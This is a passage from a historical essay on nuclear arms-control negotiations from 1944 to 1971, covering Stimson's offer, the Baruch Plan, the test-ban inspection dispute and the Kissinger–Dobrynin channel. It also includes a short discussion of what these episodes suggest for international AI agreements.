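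Churchill and Roosevelt met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home, in September and initialled a short secret memorandum, which appears in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill “Tube Alloys” Deal*. They rejected a suggestion that "the world should be informed" of the project with a view to an international agreement, though Bohr had suggested only a private approach to one ally. They agreed to keep collaborating with each other after the war and called for enquiries to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

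Bohr's unofficial route to the president seems to have hurt him. One of his contacts was Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice, and officials wanted to know how the two had come to discuss the subject. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, defended Bohr's discretion to Roosevelt, and noted in *Bush's Memo of Conference* that Bohr had declined a Soviet invitation to visit. The next day Bush and General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, agreed that Bohr was unlikely to be indiscreet about the more secret matters, according to Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944). Bush thought that an international agreement should be explored.

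The memorandum, which Roosevelt and Churchill had initialled, was so secret that the American government lost track of it. According to the editors of the official text, responsible American officials had no authenticated copy after Roosevelt died, and Secretary of War Henry Stimson had to ask the British for a photocopy.

### Stimson's direct approach

In July 1945 Stimson was still sceptical of cooperation with Moscow. In *Reflections on the Basic Problems Which Confront Us* he traced the problem to the difference between a free people and one controlled by secret police, and he wanted the Soviet government to liberalise before it received any atomic information. He changed his mind after Hiroshima. His *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945), dated 11 September, was the first serious proposal inside the American government for something like a mutual pause.

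Stimson wrote that the United States should make a direct proposal to the Soviet Union after talking to the British. The United States would stop making and improving atomic bombs if the Soviets and the British agreed to do the same. It would impound its existing bombs if all three governments promised not to use atomic bombs without the consent of all three. They might also share the commercial benefits of atomic energy.

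Stimson insisted that the proposal come from the United States and go straight to Moscow. He expected the Soviets to ignore a proposal from a group of nations that included many small ones, and he expected little from a public debate. France, China and the United Nations could join later. He also thought delay was dangerous, because if the United States went on negotiating about other matters "having this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip", the Soviets would grow more suspicious and work harder to build a bomb. He admitted that his approach was a gamble on Soviet good faith and might help the Soviets produce bombs a little sooner.

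He said nothing about inspection. He wanted to approach the Soviet government privately, but with a firm offer that it could have accepted, refused or published.

### From the cabinet to the United Nations

The cabinet discussed the subject on 21 September, just before Stimson retired. By a rough count from the notes at the Truman Library (*Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945*), about half of those who spoke backed him, three wanted to study the matter or wait, and three, led by Treasury Secretary Fred Vinson, were opposed. Vinson asked whether the United States should give everything and receive nothing. Truman pointed out that they were discussing an exchange of scientific knowledge, not industrial know-how.

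The notes are brief and do not mention the offer to stop work. The cabinet seems to have argued about whether to give away the secret of the bomb, which Stimson had not proposed. As at Hyde Park, leaders had considered a broader and riskier idea than the one put to them. Robert Patterson, Stimson's successor, tried to correct the misunderstanding in a *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*. He restated the offer to halt production and pointed out that Stimson had not recommended revealing how to make the weapon.

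Public opinion made the broader version politically dangerous. Some 70 per cent of the public and over 90 per cent of the congressmen polled opposed sharing atomic secrets, according to a history of the project by OSTI, the Energy Department's information office. Truman told Stimson that he agreed with his approach, but in his message to Congress on 3 October he named Britain and Canada as the first countries to consult and left out the Soviet Union.

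Secretary of State James Byrnes raised a more substantial objection on 23 October, when he said that cooperation depended on free inspection at all times, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945). He said American representatives could hardly get around in Romania and Bulgaria, and he expected worse in the Soviet Union. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb, had told Byrnes that Stalin should have been approached a month earlier. When Byrnes pressed him about inspection, Oppenheimer admitted that the situation was pretty bad.

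In November Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers publicly called for a United Nations commission on atomic energy without first consulting the Soviet government. In December Byrnes went to Moscow with a plan that began with exchanges of scientific information and moved towards inspection. Stalin agreed to the commission, and the General Assembly set it up in January 1946. By then Byrnes had offended powerful congressmen by leaving them out of policymaking, which Zaidi and Dafoe think helped to undermine the policy.

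A committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal then produced the most detailed American plan. Its experts, led by Oppenheimer, thought inspection alone would never be enough. They proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. It would spread the plants among countries so that no state would have a great advantage if the arrangement collapsed. Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal, and Baruch changed it considerably. He wanted to remove the Security Council veto on atomic matters, promise swift punishment for violators, and begin with a survey of Soviet resources. He presented his plan publicly on 14 June 1946, and Andrei Gromyko gave the Soviet reply five days later.

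| Proposal | What the United States would do | What the Soviet Union would do | How anyone would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimson, September 1945 | Stop making bombs and impound existing ones | Stop work on a bomb | Not specified |
| Acheson–Lilienthal, March 1946 | Transfer bombs, material and plants in stages, once the authority existed | Place mines and dangerous plants under the authority | International ownership, with inspection of civil plants |
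| Baruch, June 1946 | Give up its advantage in stages, mostly later ones | Allow an early survey of its resources and forgo its veto | Inspection, and punishment that no state could veto |
| Gromyko, June 1946 | Destroy all bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect | Promise not to make or use bombs | National laws, and committees subject to the veto |

Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to expose its secrets while the United States kept its bombs and could still withdraw. Gromyko's plan would have disarmed the United States with little assurance that the Soviet Union was not building its own bombs. When the commission voted in December, ten members supported the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

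Writers disagree about how sincere the Americans were. The foreword to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* calls the plan an early, serious attempt at control, while the historian Shane Maddock, whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite, has suggested that Baruch designed it as propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

### Whether a private approach could have worked

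Several people at the time thought the Americans had missed their chance by not approaching Stalin early and privately. Evidence of Soviet espionage partly supports this view. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British and later the American project, had been passing information to Moscow since 1941, and in 1945 he supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Telling Stalin that the project existed, as Bohr proposed, would therefore have given away almost nothing. Stalin also knew that his allies were hiding it from him, so their silence lost them some of his trust.

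The timing of Stalin's decisions makes it less likely that Stimson's offer would have worked. Stalin had approved a small atomic programme during the war. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, his government put a greatly expanded one under Lavrenty Beria, the head of his security apparatus. Stimson signed his memorandum three weeks later. By then, Stalin would have had to stop while only the United States had working bombs and the knowledge to make more. Even if impounded, those bombs would still have been on American soil. And since Stimson had provided no inspection, Stalin could have accepted the halt and carried on in secret, and American officials would have suspected him of doing so.

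A private approach in September 1945 would therefore probably not have prevented the Soviet bomb. Bohr proposed his approach earlier, when the Soviet programme was small and nobody had seen the weapon used, so it had a somewhat better chance. It would also have been a way to learn what Stalin wanted without giving up much. But Stalin already had spies in his allies' laboratories, so he may have seen little reason to bargain for information he was already getting.

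This weakens Stimson's offer more than his main argument. He assumed that the Soviets would have a bomb within four to twenty years, and he cared less about the date than about whether they would be cooperative when they got it. They tested one in August 1949, almost exactly four years later. Better relations might have made the arms race less severe even if they had not prevented it. However, the two governments also clashed over Eastern Europe, Iran and Turkey, and Zaidi and Dafoe judge that any of several causes would have been enough to make control fail. They admit that historians know much less about Soviet thinking than about American thinking.

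American leaders also had a poor idea of how long their advantage would last. Bush and James Conant, another senior science adviser, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. From November 1945, Groves usually estimated twenty years. He based this partly on secret efforts to corner the world's uranium, so few people could challenge his estimate. Groves led Truman to believe in a long monopoly, which, in Saunders's terms, gave Truman a reason to think that the existing situation served him well.

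### The nuclear analogy in AI governance

Zaidi and Dafoe studied this period for lessons about AI and are mostly critical of secrecy. They argue that it gave power to Groves and led to bad decisions. In January 1946, for instance, military planners called for 196 bombs, though the country had only about seven at the end of that year. Truman told his cabinet that he did not know the number, according to another set of notes at the Truman Library. But Zaidi and Dafoe also accept that secrecy can allow cooperative gestures that a hostile public would punish. Groves kept facts from the people who had to make decisions, whereas two sides can sound each other out in confidence and hide only the fact that they are talking.

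Zaidi and Dafoe also list weaknesses in the comparison, including the role of private companies, the difficulty of detecting AI work, and a difference in what it means to fall behind. Once a state can retaliate after any nuclear attack, more weapons add little to its security. Zaidi and Dafoe see no such point for AI, so a country that accepted a freeze while in second place might never feel safe.

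*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Critics of these comparisons object that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Hatz replies that many of the works use nuclear history to get concepts for describing rivalry, to learn what won't work, and to show that governments have seriously considered radical proposals, rather than to propose copying nuclear institutions. Her defence is persuasive for the first two uses but weaker for the third, because governments seriously considered the Baruch Plan and it failed.

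The larger difficulty is that the same failure supports several lessons. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues blame a plan that would have locked in American dominance. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, which campaigns for AI agreements, blames countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that a single powerful monopoly may be less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. All three explanations fit the events of 1946, and one case cannot show which is right. If the problem was unfairness, a more balanced first offer might help, but if it was sovereignty, even a fair offer would meet resistance once it called for inspectors.

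Researchers also disagree about what Szilard achieved. Katja Grace, whose work Hatz summarises, found that his success was limited or ambiguous, though his efforts probably helped later censorship to develop. Toby Ord draws a more pessimistic lesson from Soviet spying, arguing that key ideas would leak even from AI projects guarded as closely as the wartime bomb laboratory. Rivals would therefore stay close behind, leaving a leading developer little time for safety work at the end. If Ord is right, a developer cannot rely on secrecy to give it time to slow down safely alone, and would need its rivals to slow down too.

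The nuclear comparison may be most useful to negotiators on verification. Mauricio Baker, in another work that Hatz reviews, argues that verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear ones if inspectors focus on hardware such as chips and governments develop the methods in advance. Stimson had no such methods to support his offer, and Byrnes could stop the discussion by asking whether inspectors would be able to travel.

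## The nuclear test ban, 1958 to 1963

From late 1958 to the end of August 1961, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested no nuclear weapons, although no treaty obliged them to stop. This is the closest historical case of rivals pausing a technology programme. The pause began with a study of inspection, the subject on which the Baruch Plan had failed. The three governments commissioned the study before they had promised each other anything.

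Fallout had made testing unpopular. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, count 231 atmospheric tests by the three countries between 1953 and 1958. An American test in 1954 contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and contributed to the death of a crew member. President Dwight Eisenhower wanted to stop testing, but the Atomic Energy Commission and the Pentagon did not. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet government announced that it was halting its tests. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to Eisenhower that Moscow would consider itself free to resume if the others kept testing, according to a contemporary press report (*END OF NUCLEAR TESTS*, Papers Past).

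### The Conference of Experts and the moratorium

Since 1946 American diplomats had wanted a working system of control before any political commitment, and Soviet diplomats had wanted the ban first. The Conference of Experts, which met in Geneva in the summer of 1958, avoided this quarrel by having scientists from both blocs discuss only whether anyone could detect a secret test.

The experts examined four methods: sampling the air for radioactive debris, and recording sound waves, seismic waves and electromagnetic signals. They concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton, about a fifteenth of the Hiroshima bomb, and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. They did not settle who would staff the posts or who would decide that a suspicious tremor needed an on-site inspection.

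The experts finished on 21 August. The next day Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same, and to open treaty talks on 31 October. All three countries hurried through more tests in September and October and then stopped. The moratorium consisted of parallel public statements. It had no agreed text or inspectors, and any of the three could end it by announcing its end.

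The scientific agreement began to break down within months. American analysts studied a new series of underground tests and concluded that explosions were much harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. The president's science advisers announced this on 5 January 1959. Soviet negotiators called it a "diversion" and refused to reopen the technical questions, and the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, expected them to see a breach of faith. As Burr and Montford explain, the analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. Soviet scientists had rightly challenged the figures, but the American work was so highly classified that nobody found the error for several years.

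The two sides nevertheless got closer. The Soviet Union had insisted on a veto over inspections, but in May 1959 Khrushchev suggested a fixed annual quota of visits, which would make votes on each one unnecessary. He named no figure and said only that "no large number would be necessary". By the spring of 1960 the negotiators had the outline of a treaty that would ban all but small underground tests and place a moratorium on those. They left the number of inspections and the length of the moratorium to the leaders, who were due to meet in Paris in May.

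### The U-2 and the return to testing

On 1 May 1960 Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory. The Paris summit collapsed, and the Geneva talks achieved little for the rest of Eisenhower's term. ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue* summarises the political scientist Joslyn Barnhart's argument that Khrushchev was ready for better relations and would have kept pursuing them even after the flight if Eisenhower had not publicly flaunted American spying. On this view, the publicity did more harm than the flight, because it made the flight impossible to overlook. Nobody can test that, but the incident certainly strengthened the Soviet belief that inspection meant espionage. A State Department editorial note records that in July 1962 Khrushchev was still making "many references to U-2" in a long conversation with the American ambassador that also covered inspection.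 He had some grounds for suspicion, since Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union.

The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during the Berlin crisis, and American officials tried to work out how long it had been preparing. One of them, Herbert Scoville, thought that the logistics had probably begun in the spring of 1961 and the main build-up in July, while design work had continued vigorously since 1958. His estimate appears in the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*.

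If Scoville was right, Soviet negotiators talked in Geneva for months while their colleagues prepared the test sites. But the design work did not violate the moratorium, which covered only explosions, and American laboratories also kept working. The physicist Hans Bethe had argued in 1958 that a long halt would suit the United States, which he thought was better placed to keep developing weapons without tests. Smaller research likewise continues during Anthropic's delay of late 2026. Such a pause delays a programme by less than the length of the pause, and whoever has prepared most during it gains most when it ends. President John F. Kennedy ordered underground tests within two weeks of the Soviet resumption, but he did not resume atmospheric testing until April 1962.

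In September 1961 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, also proposed a ban on atmospheric tests alone, which would need no inspectors. The Soviet Union had rejected a similar offer in 1959 and rejected this one too. According to Kimball and Boese's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*, the nuclear powers, which by then included France, carried out a record 178 tests in 1962.

### What the inspections were for

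The dispute over a complete ban was about underground explosions. Seismometers recorded tremors that scientists could not identify as earthquakes or tests, and the Americans wanted inspectors to visit a sample of the sites. They asked for one inspection for every five unidentified events. Soviet scientists claimed their country had no more than 60 such events a year, which would have meant 12 inspections a year. American scientists thought there were more, so Washington wanted the quota to rise to 20 if the number reached 100.

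To see what was at stake, suppose there are 60 unidentified events in a year and inspectors choose at random which to visit.

| Inspections a year | Chance of catching a single illegal test | Chance of catching at least one of five illegal tests |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 23% |
| 7 | 12% | 47% |
| 10 | 17% | 61% |
| 12 | 20% | 69% |

Real inspectors would do better, because intelligence reports would help them choose where to inspect. Every proposed quota is weak against a single test, but a country would probably need a series of tests to develop a new weapon, and against a series seven inspections are considerably better than three. Khrushchev argued instead that the mere possibility of a visit would have a "sobering effect". Two or three inspections might be enough for that purpose.

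The Soviet government was willing to accept three inspections a year until November 1961, when it withdrew the offer and said that each country's own instruments were enough. American negotiators therefore spent much of 1962 trying to get the Soviets to accept inspections in principle again, and they avoided naming a number until that was settled.

### How a number became an offer

In September 1962, scientists at a Pugwash conference, an unofficial East–West meeting, discussed sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", that could reduce the need for inspectors. Khrushchev (1962) wrote to Kennedy on 28 September that "the scientists are already in agreement" and that governments could now move quickly. Kennedy later told him that none of the American signatories had represented the government or was a seismologist. Khrushchev had mistaken a Track Two discussion for an official position.

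Kennedy's own language was friendly and imprecise. In October he wrote in *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev* that the automatic stations would have to be supplemented by "a modest number of on-site inspections", but he did not say how many. According to another State Department editorial note, the two leaders agreed in principle to return to arms control as they ended the Cuban missile crisis on 28 October, and Kennedy gave priority to a test ban.

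Two days later Arthur Dean, the chief American disarmament negotiator, met Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, in New York. They met again on 7 November. Khrushchev later maintained that Dean had told Kuznetsov the United States might accept between two and four inspections a year. Dean gave his version in a letter of February 1963 (Dean 1963, in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*). William Foster, who directed the American arms control agency, gave another version in a public statement in Geneva, which appears in the State Department's *Disto 1129 from Geneva*.

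| Meeting | Dean's account | Foster's account | Soviet account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 1962 | Kuznetsov asked whether two or three inspections would do, and Dean answered "emphatically no" | Kuznetsov rejected all inspection; Dean mentioned a "small number" and no figure | Dean suggested two to four |
| 7 November 1962 | Kuznetsov demanded a maximum of two or three; Dean said eight to ten | Kuznetsov's prepared text still excluded inspection; Dean said eight to ten | A Soviet diplomat checked the figure afterwards and repeated "eight to ten" |

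The last entry also comes from Foster, who said that Roland Timerbaev of the Soviet mission had approached Dean's aide after the second meeting to confirm the numbers. If so, nobody simply misheard Dean on 7 November. However, the American accounts differ on what Kuznetsov said at both meetings, although Dean insisted that there "can't possibly be any misunderstanding". The Soviet version also varied. Khrushchev wrote of two to four inspections, while in February Kuznetsov told the Geneva conference that Dean had accepted three. Without a Soviet record of the October meeting, it is impossible to tell whether Kuznetsov believed he had heard a figure or his superiors added one later.

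Dean's letter nevertheless suggests how someone could have misunderstood him. By his own account, he told Kuznetsov at their first meeting that if Moscow accepted the principle of inspection "they would find us reasonable". At the second, Kuznetsov reminded him that he had spoken of a small number of inspections, and Dean decided on the spot to explain what "small" meant. He meant fewer than twelve, but a Soviet diplomat, whose government had never gone above three, could easily have taken it to mean three.

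Khrushchev may also have heard the number elsewhere. *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor* records an account from Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor who carried messages between the leaders. Cousins said a Soviet official named Zhukov claimed that Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, had told him two or three inspections would be enough. This is third-hand, and Wiesner may have meant that the number was technically adequate or that it was a first step in bargaining. But Khrushchev would have taken a remark from someone so close to the president more seriously than Dean's formal figure, which he could have dismissed as an opening bid.

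### The offer and the January talks

On 19 December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy and accepted two or three inspections a year. He regarded this as a final concession and believed, or said he believed, that it met an American demand. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied on 28 December that there seemed to have been "some misunderstanding". He wrote that Dean had mentioned only eight to ten, which was already a large reduction from twelve to twenty, and that he had hoped Khrushchev would make an equivalent move from two or three.

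Foster met two Soviet envoys, Nikolai Fedorenko and Semyon Tsarapkin, ten times between 14 and 31 January, and British diplomats joined after the fourth meeting. On 20 January the White House released Kennedy's letter. Two days later Foster said he still wanted the talks to be private but that publication might have changed their nature, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 22, among U.S.S.R., U.K., and U.S. Interlocutors*. Fedorenko replied that the Soviet side had not started it.

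Foster suggested that they might agree on some number "x" of inspections. Tsarapkin answered that for his government there was no "x". Moscow thought no inspections were necessary and had offered its figure as a basis for agreement, not bargaining. Foster wanted to set the number aside and settle how inspections would work, since a quota would be useless if the host could obstruct the visits. Tsarapkin wanted to settle the number first, because he thought the Americans were using technical questions to raise it. Both had a point. Wiesner wrote soon afterwards, in his *Memorandum from Wiesner to Fisher, February 12*, that the United States had no clear position on many of the other issues and might therefore not seem serious about wanting a treaty.

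Fedorenko ended the private talks on 31 January and moved the subject to the disarmament conference in Geneva. American officials saw this as a tactic to put them under pressure from other governments, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks. The United States then lowered its demand to seven inspections a year, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*. Burr and Montford add that Kennedy would have considered six or even five if the two sides agreed on the arrangements. Khrushchev stayed at three, so the gap at its narrowest was two inspections a year.

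By then the figure had become a political problem for Khrushchev. According to Wittner's *Norman Cousins and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963*, Khrushchev had persuaded the rest of the Soviet leadership to accept two or three inspections, and Kennedy's refusal left him angry and feeling betrayed. Zhukov told Cousins that Soviet leaders thought they had been "hoodwinked", and that Khrushchev needed results to show for his policy of seeking agreement with the West. Soviet officials had a reason to exaggerate this, since a leader in trouble at home can ask for better terms. But a leader who had talked reluctant colleagues into a concession, and then learned that the other side had never asked for it, would have found it hard to ask them for more.

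### Cousins's visits and the speech

Cousins edited the *Saturday Review* and was co-chairman of SANE, the largest American group campaigning against nuclear tests. Pope John XXIII had asked him to see Khrushchev about relations with the Vatican. Before he left, he met Kennedy and offered to carry a message about peace. Kennedy asked him to persuade Khrushchev that the United States wanted a test ban. Cousins spent more than three hours with Khrushchev in December 1962. The letter offering inspections followed five days later.

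Kennedy used Cousins again once the talks had broken down. On 12 March 1963 he spent 80 minutes with Cousins and asked him to return to Moscow. Cousins held no office, so he could offer nothing and Kennedy could have disowned anything he said, but Khrushchev knew that he came straight from the president. In April the two men talked for six hours at Khrushchev's country retreat. Khrushchev began by complaining about the inspections but ended by accepting that there had been "an honest misunderstanding", which gave both leaders a way to stop arguing about who had deceived whom. He said that the next move was Kennedy's.

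Kennedy and Macmillan also used the official channel, sending Khrushchev a joint letter on 15 April 1963 (*Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, 1963). Their ambassadors met him that month. *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* (The Press, 1963) reports that, according to American officials, the number of inspections had not come up. The two leaders proposed sending senior representatives to Moscow, and Khrushchev eventually agreed.

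Back in Washington, Cousins urged Kennedy to make a speech offering the Russian people an end to the Cold War, and Cousins's draft went to Kennedy's speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen. On 10 June, at American University, Kennedy announced the Moscow talks and said that the United States would conduct no more atmospheric tests as long as other countries refrained. Khrushchev called it the best speech by any president since Roosevelt. The speech gave him something to show his colleagues, and he could check the promise about atmospheric tests without sending inspectors to America.

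### The July talks and what the treaty left out

On 2 July Khrushchev announced that he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and withdrew his offer of inspections. Kennedy sent Averell Harriman, a former ambassador to Moscow, with instructions to seek the most comprehensive treaty he could get, and Britain sent Lord Hailsham. At their first meeting, on 15 July, Khrushchev refused even a single inspection. He compared American assurances about spying to a cat's promise to eat only the mice in a room and leave the bacon. Carl Kaysen, a member of the American delegation, recalled that the Soviet geophysicists he and his colleagues knew did not answer their telephones, which suggested that nobody in Moscow planned to discuss underground tests.

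Harriman and Hailsham therefore worked on the limited ban. They gave little attention to a Soviet proposal for a non-aggression pact and had a text in ten days. The three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

The treaty left underground tests legal, provided that their debris stayed within the country that carried them out. This exemption let the negotiators set aside the inspection dispute. Instruments could detect explosions in the atmosphere, in space and underwater from a distance, for instance by picking up radioactive debris that drifted across borders. Only underground explosions resembled earthquakes, so once the ban excluded them, nobody needed inspectors, automatic stations or an agreed definition of "small".

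The treaty did not ban underground tests, and Kennedy won the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff by promising an aggressive programme of them. According to a later essay in The New York Review of Books, the total volume of testing increased after the treaty, and the military perfected multiple warheads and missile defences underground. Kimball and Boese think that the treaty also weakened public pressure for a full ban by ending the most visible tests. France and China refused to sign and went on testing in the atmosphere. The treaty succeeded as a public health measure because it ended atmospheric testing by the three powers that signed it, but it did little to slow weapons development.

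### What made the treaty possible

Wittner considers Cousins's role critical, and Kuznick, in *Peace For All Time*, argues that his mediation made the thaw between the leaders possible. Glenn Seaborg, then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, thought the April meeting had helped make history. Kennedy's aide Arthur Schlesinger doubted that the State Department would have proposed the American University speech on its own. There is good evidence that Cousins affected the timing and tone. The evidence for what he and Khrushchev said to each other is weaker, because much of it comes from Cousins's own memoir.

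Private contact also caused some of the damage that Cousins had to repair. The confusion over two or three inspections arose from confidential conversations of which the participants kept no agreed record. If they had written a short joint note after the October meeting stating that no number had been discussed, Khrushchev would have found it much harder to tell his colleagues that the Americans had asked for three.

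Others credit the Cuban missile crisis. Khrushchev wrote in December 1962 that the end of the crisis had made a test ban easier to agree on, and the crisis plainly made both leaders more eager for an agreement. But it did not move their positions very far. Khrushchev's offer after the crisis was about the same as the one he had withdrawn in 1961, and the talks failed again within three months. The crisis helps explain why the leaders kept trying after that failure, but it explains less about the terms they settled on.

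Better detection had a limited effect on the treaty. The United States was able to reduce its demand from twenty inspections to seven because of its own research, but the Soviet Union did not respond, and the treaty included no inspections. The Western powers had been offering an atmospheric ban since 1959, so they were not waiting for new instruments. Detection mattered mainly because atmospheric tests were already easy enough to see.

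China is probably part of the reason Khrushchev accepted in July 1963 what he had refused before. His quarrel with Mao Zedong was getting worse, and Soviet and Chinese delegations were holding bitter talks in Moscow at about the time Harriman was negotiating there. Harriman believed that Khrushchev wanted the treaty partly to isolate Beijing. Given that motive and both governments' fear of another Cuban missile crisis, they might well have reached a limited ban without Cousins, though perhaps not that summer.

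It is less certain that the misunderstanding prevented a complete ban. Kennedy was prepared to go down to five inspections, and Khrushchev had once obtained approval for three. Two well-informed leaders could perhaps have closed that gap, but Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". If that was his real objection, he could not have gone above three, and a more careful conversation in New York would mainly have let Kennedy learn this eight months earlier.

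## The Kissinger–Dobrynin channel and the first limits on strategic arms, 1967 to 1972

The test ban did not limit how many nuclear missiles the United States and the Soviet Union could build. By 1967 both were also developing anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems to shoot down incoming missiles. Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary, feared that each side would respond to the other's defenses by building more missiles to overwhelm them.

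In June 1967 President Lyndon Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in Glassboro, New Jersey, where McNamara urged Kosygin to forgo a race in missile defence. Kosygin replied angrily that "defense is moral, aggression is immoral!", according to a history by Hal Brands that ChinaTalk quotes. Johnson left without a date for talks, but he had learned that the Soviet leaders did not yet think defences contributed to the arms race.

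A year later the Soviets were willing to negotiate. Johnson announced in July 1968 that the two countries would discuss limits on strategic weapons, and in August they arranged for him to visit the Soviet Union. The White House planned to announce the visit on the morning of 21 August. The evening before, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told Johnson that troops were entering Czechoslovakia, and Johnson called off the announcement.

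Both governments still had the same reasons to want limits after the invasion, which had nothing to do with missiles. But Johnson could hardly meet the Soviet leaders that autumn without seeming to condone it, and he left office in January. His successor, Richard Nixon, began with a long review of the subject. According to Russian Life (2007), the two governments announced in October 1969 that talks would begin in Helsinki on 17 November, almost fifteen months after the cancelled announcement.

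Weapons development continued during the delay. In August 1968 the United States had only just begun to flight-test MIRVs, missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target, and it deployed the first of them in June 1970. A ban would have been easier to check before the tests, because satellites can count missile silos but not the warheads inside a missile. Another obstacle was that Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, rejected proposals for a MIRV ban.

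The Soviet Union also used the time to catch up in missile numbers, which may have made its leaders more willing to accept limits. ChinaTalk attributes the start of real negotiation to this rough parity. After American and Chinese officials met to discuss AI in 2024, it called it "absurd" to think that either country would restrain its own AI development before an obvious plateau, though it saw some use in talks about transparency.

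### How the channel worked

At his first meeting with Dobrynin, in February 1969, Nixon asked for a direct line between the White House and the Soviet leaders. Dobrynin and Kissinger met privately a few days later and kept meeting, usually in the Map Room of the White House residence. For two years their conversations were mostly general. When Kissinger tried in 1970 to get Dobrynin to agree on a procedure for settling fundamental issues, Dobrynin changed the subject to the Middle East, according to *93. Memorandum of Conversation*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. Detailed bargaining began in January 1971.

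Nixon, Kissinger and a few White House aides knew about the exchanges between Kissinger and Dobrynin. Secretary of State William Rogers, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation to the arms talks, did not. On the Soviet side, the Politburo and Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko followed the exchanges closely, and Dobrynin could consult experts in the foreign ministry.

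The two men also had different kinds of authority. Kissinger helped write his own instructions and saw Nixon almost every weekday, so he could often answer on the spot. Dobrynin had to refer even small changes of wording to Moscow, but once he brought back an answer, he spoke for the whole Soviet leadership. He also had good access to those leaders. The Office of the Historian's *39. Memorandum of Conversation* records that early in 1972 Dobrynin told Kissinger he had just spent three days with Leonid Brezhnev, the Communist Party leader.

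Kissinger and Dobrynin met without note-takers and kept no agreed record. Each wrote an account for his own superiors. Kissinger briefed Nixon in person and often wrote up the meetings later. He didn't send Nixon his memorandum on their 9 January 1971 meeting until 25 January, according to the source notes in the Office of the Historian's *A Key Point in Our Relationship*. Dobrynin's reports were usually fuller, and for some meetings his is the only account.

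Historians can now compare the two sets, because in 2007 the State Department and the Russian Foreign Ministry published them together as *Soviet-American Relations: The Détente Years*. *Kissinger Conspired with Soviet Ambassador to Keep Secretary of State in the Dark* (Burr, 2007) introduces a selection. In Kissinger's account of a meeting in September 1970 about a Soviet submarine base in Cuba, he warned Dobrynin that the two countries had reached a turning point and that Moscow had to choose between conciliation and confrontation. Dobrynin's account omits this warning. Burr suggests that Kissinger may have added tough language to please Nixon.

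Dobrynin also recorded remarks that Kissinger left out. On 9 January 1971, by Dobrynin's account, Kissinger explained that the election would take up 1972, so "all that realistically remains is just 1971". This showed the Soviet leaders that Nixon was in a hurry. Two weeks earlier, Kissinger had hinted that they should not give high-level meetings to Senator Edmund Muskie, a likely Democratic candidate for president. Dobrynin advised Moscow to receive Muskie because such visits could help put pressure on Nixon. Kissinger was therefore revealing Nixon's political worries in conversations that no American diplomat could review.

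### The bargain of January to May 1971

By the end of 1970 the formal Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which alternated between Helsinki and Vienna, had stalled over which weapons to limit first. The Soviet delegation proposed an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) agreement, with limits on offensive missiles to follow. Nixon and Kissinger refused because the Soviet Union was rapidly adding land-based missiles while the United States was not, and once they gave up Safeguard, the planned American ABM system, they would have little left to offer in exchange for a halt. But Congress was growing reluctant to pay for Safeguard, so the two men could not wait indefinitely.

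Garrity and Mahan, in *Nixon and Arms Control*, use Nixon's secret White House recordings to trace the next exchanges. On 9 January Kissinger told Dobrynin that the United States would accept a separate ABM agreement if the Soviet Union started no new land-based intercontinental missiles until the two sides had a formal agreement on offensive weapons. Nixon and the Soviet leadership would set this out in letters, and the delegations would work out the details. Dobrynin replied on 23 January that Moscow might well accept a combined deal, and in February he confirmed that the Politburo agreed in principle.

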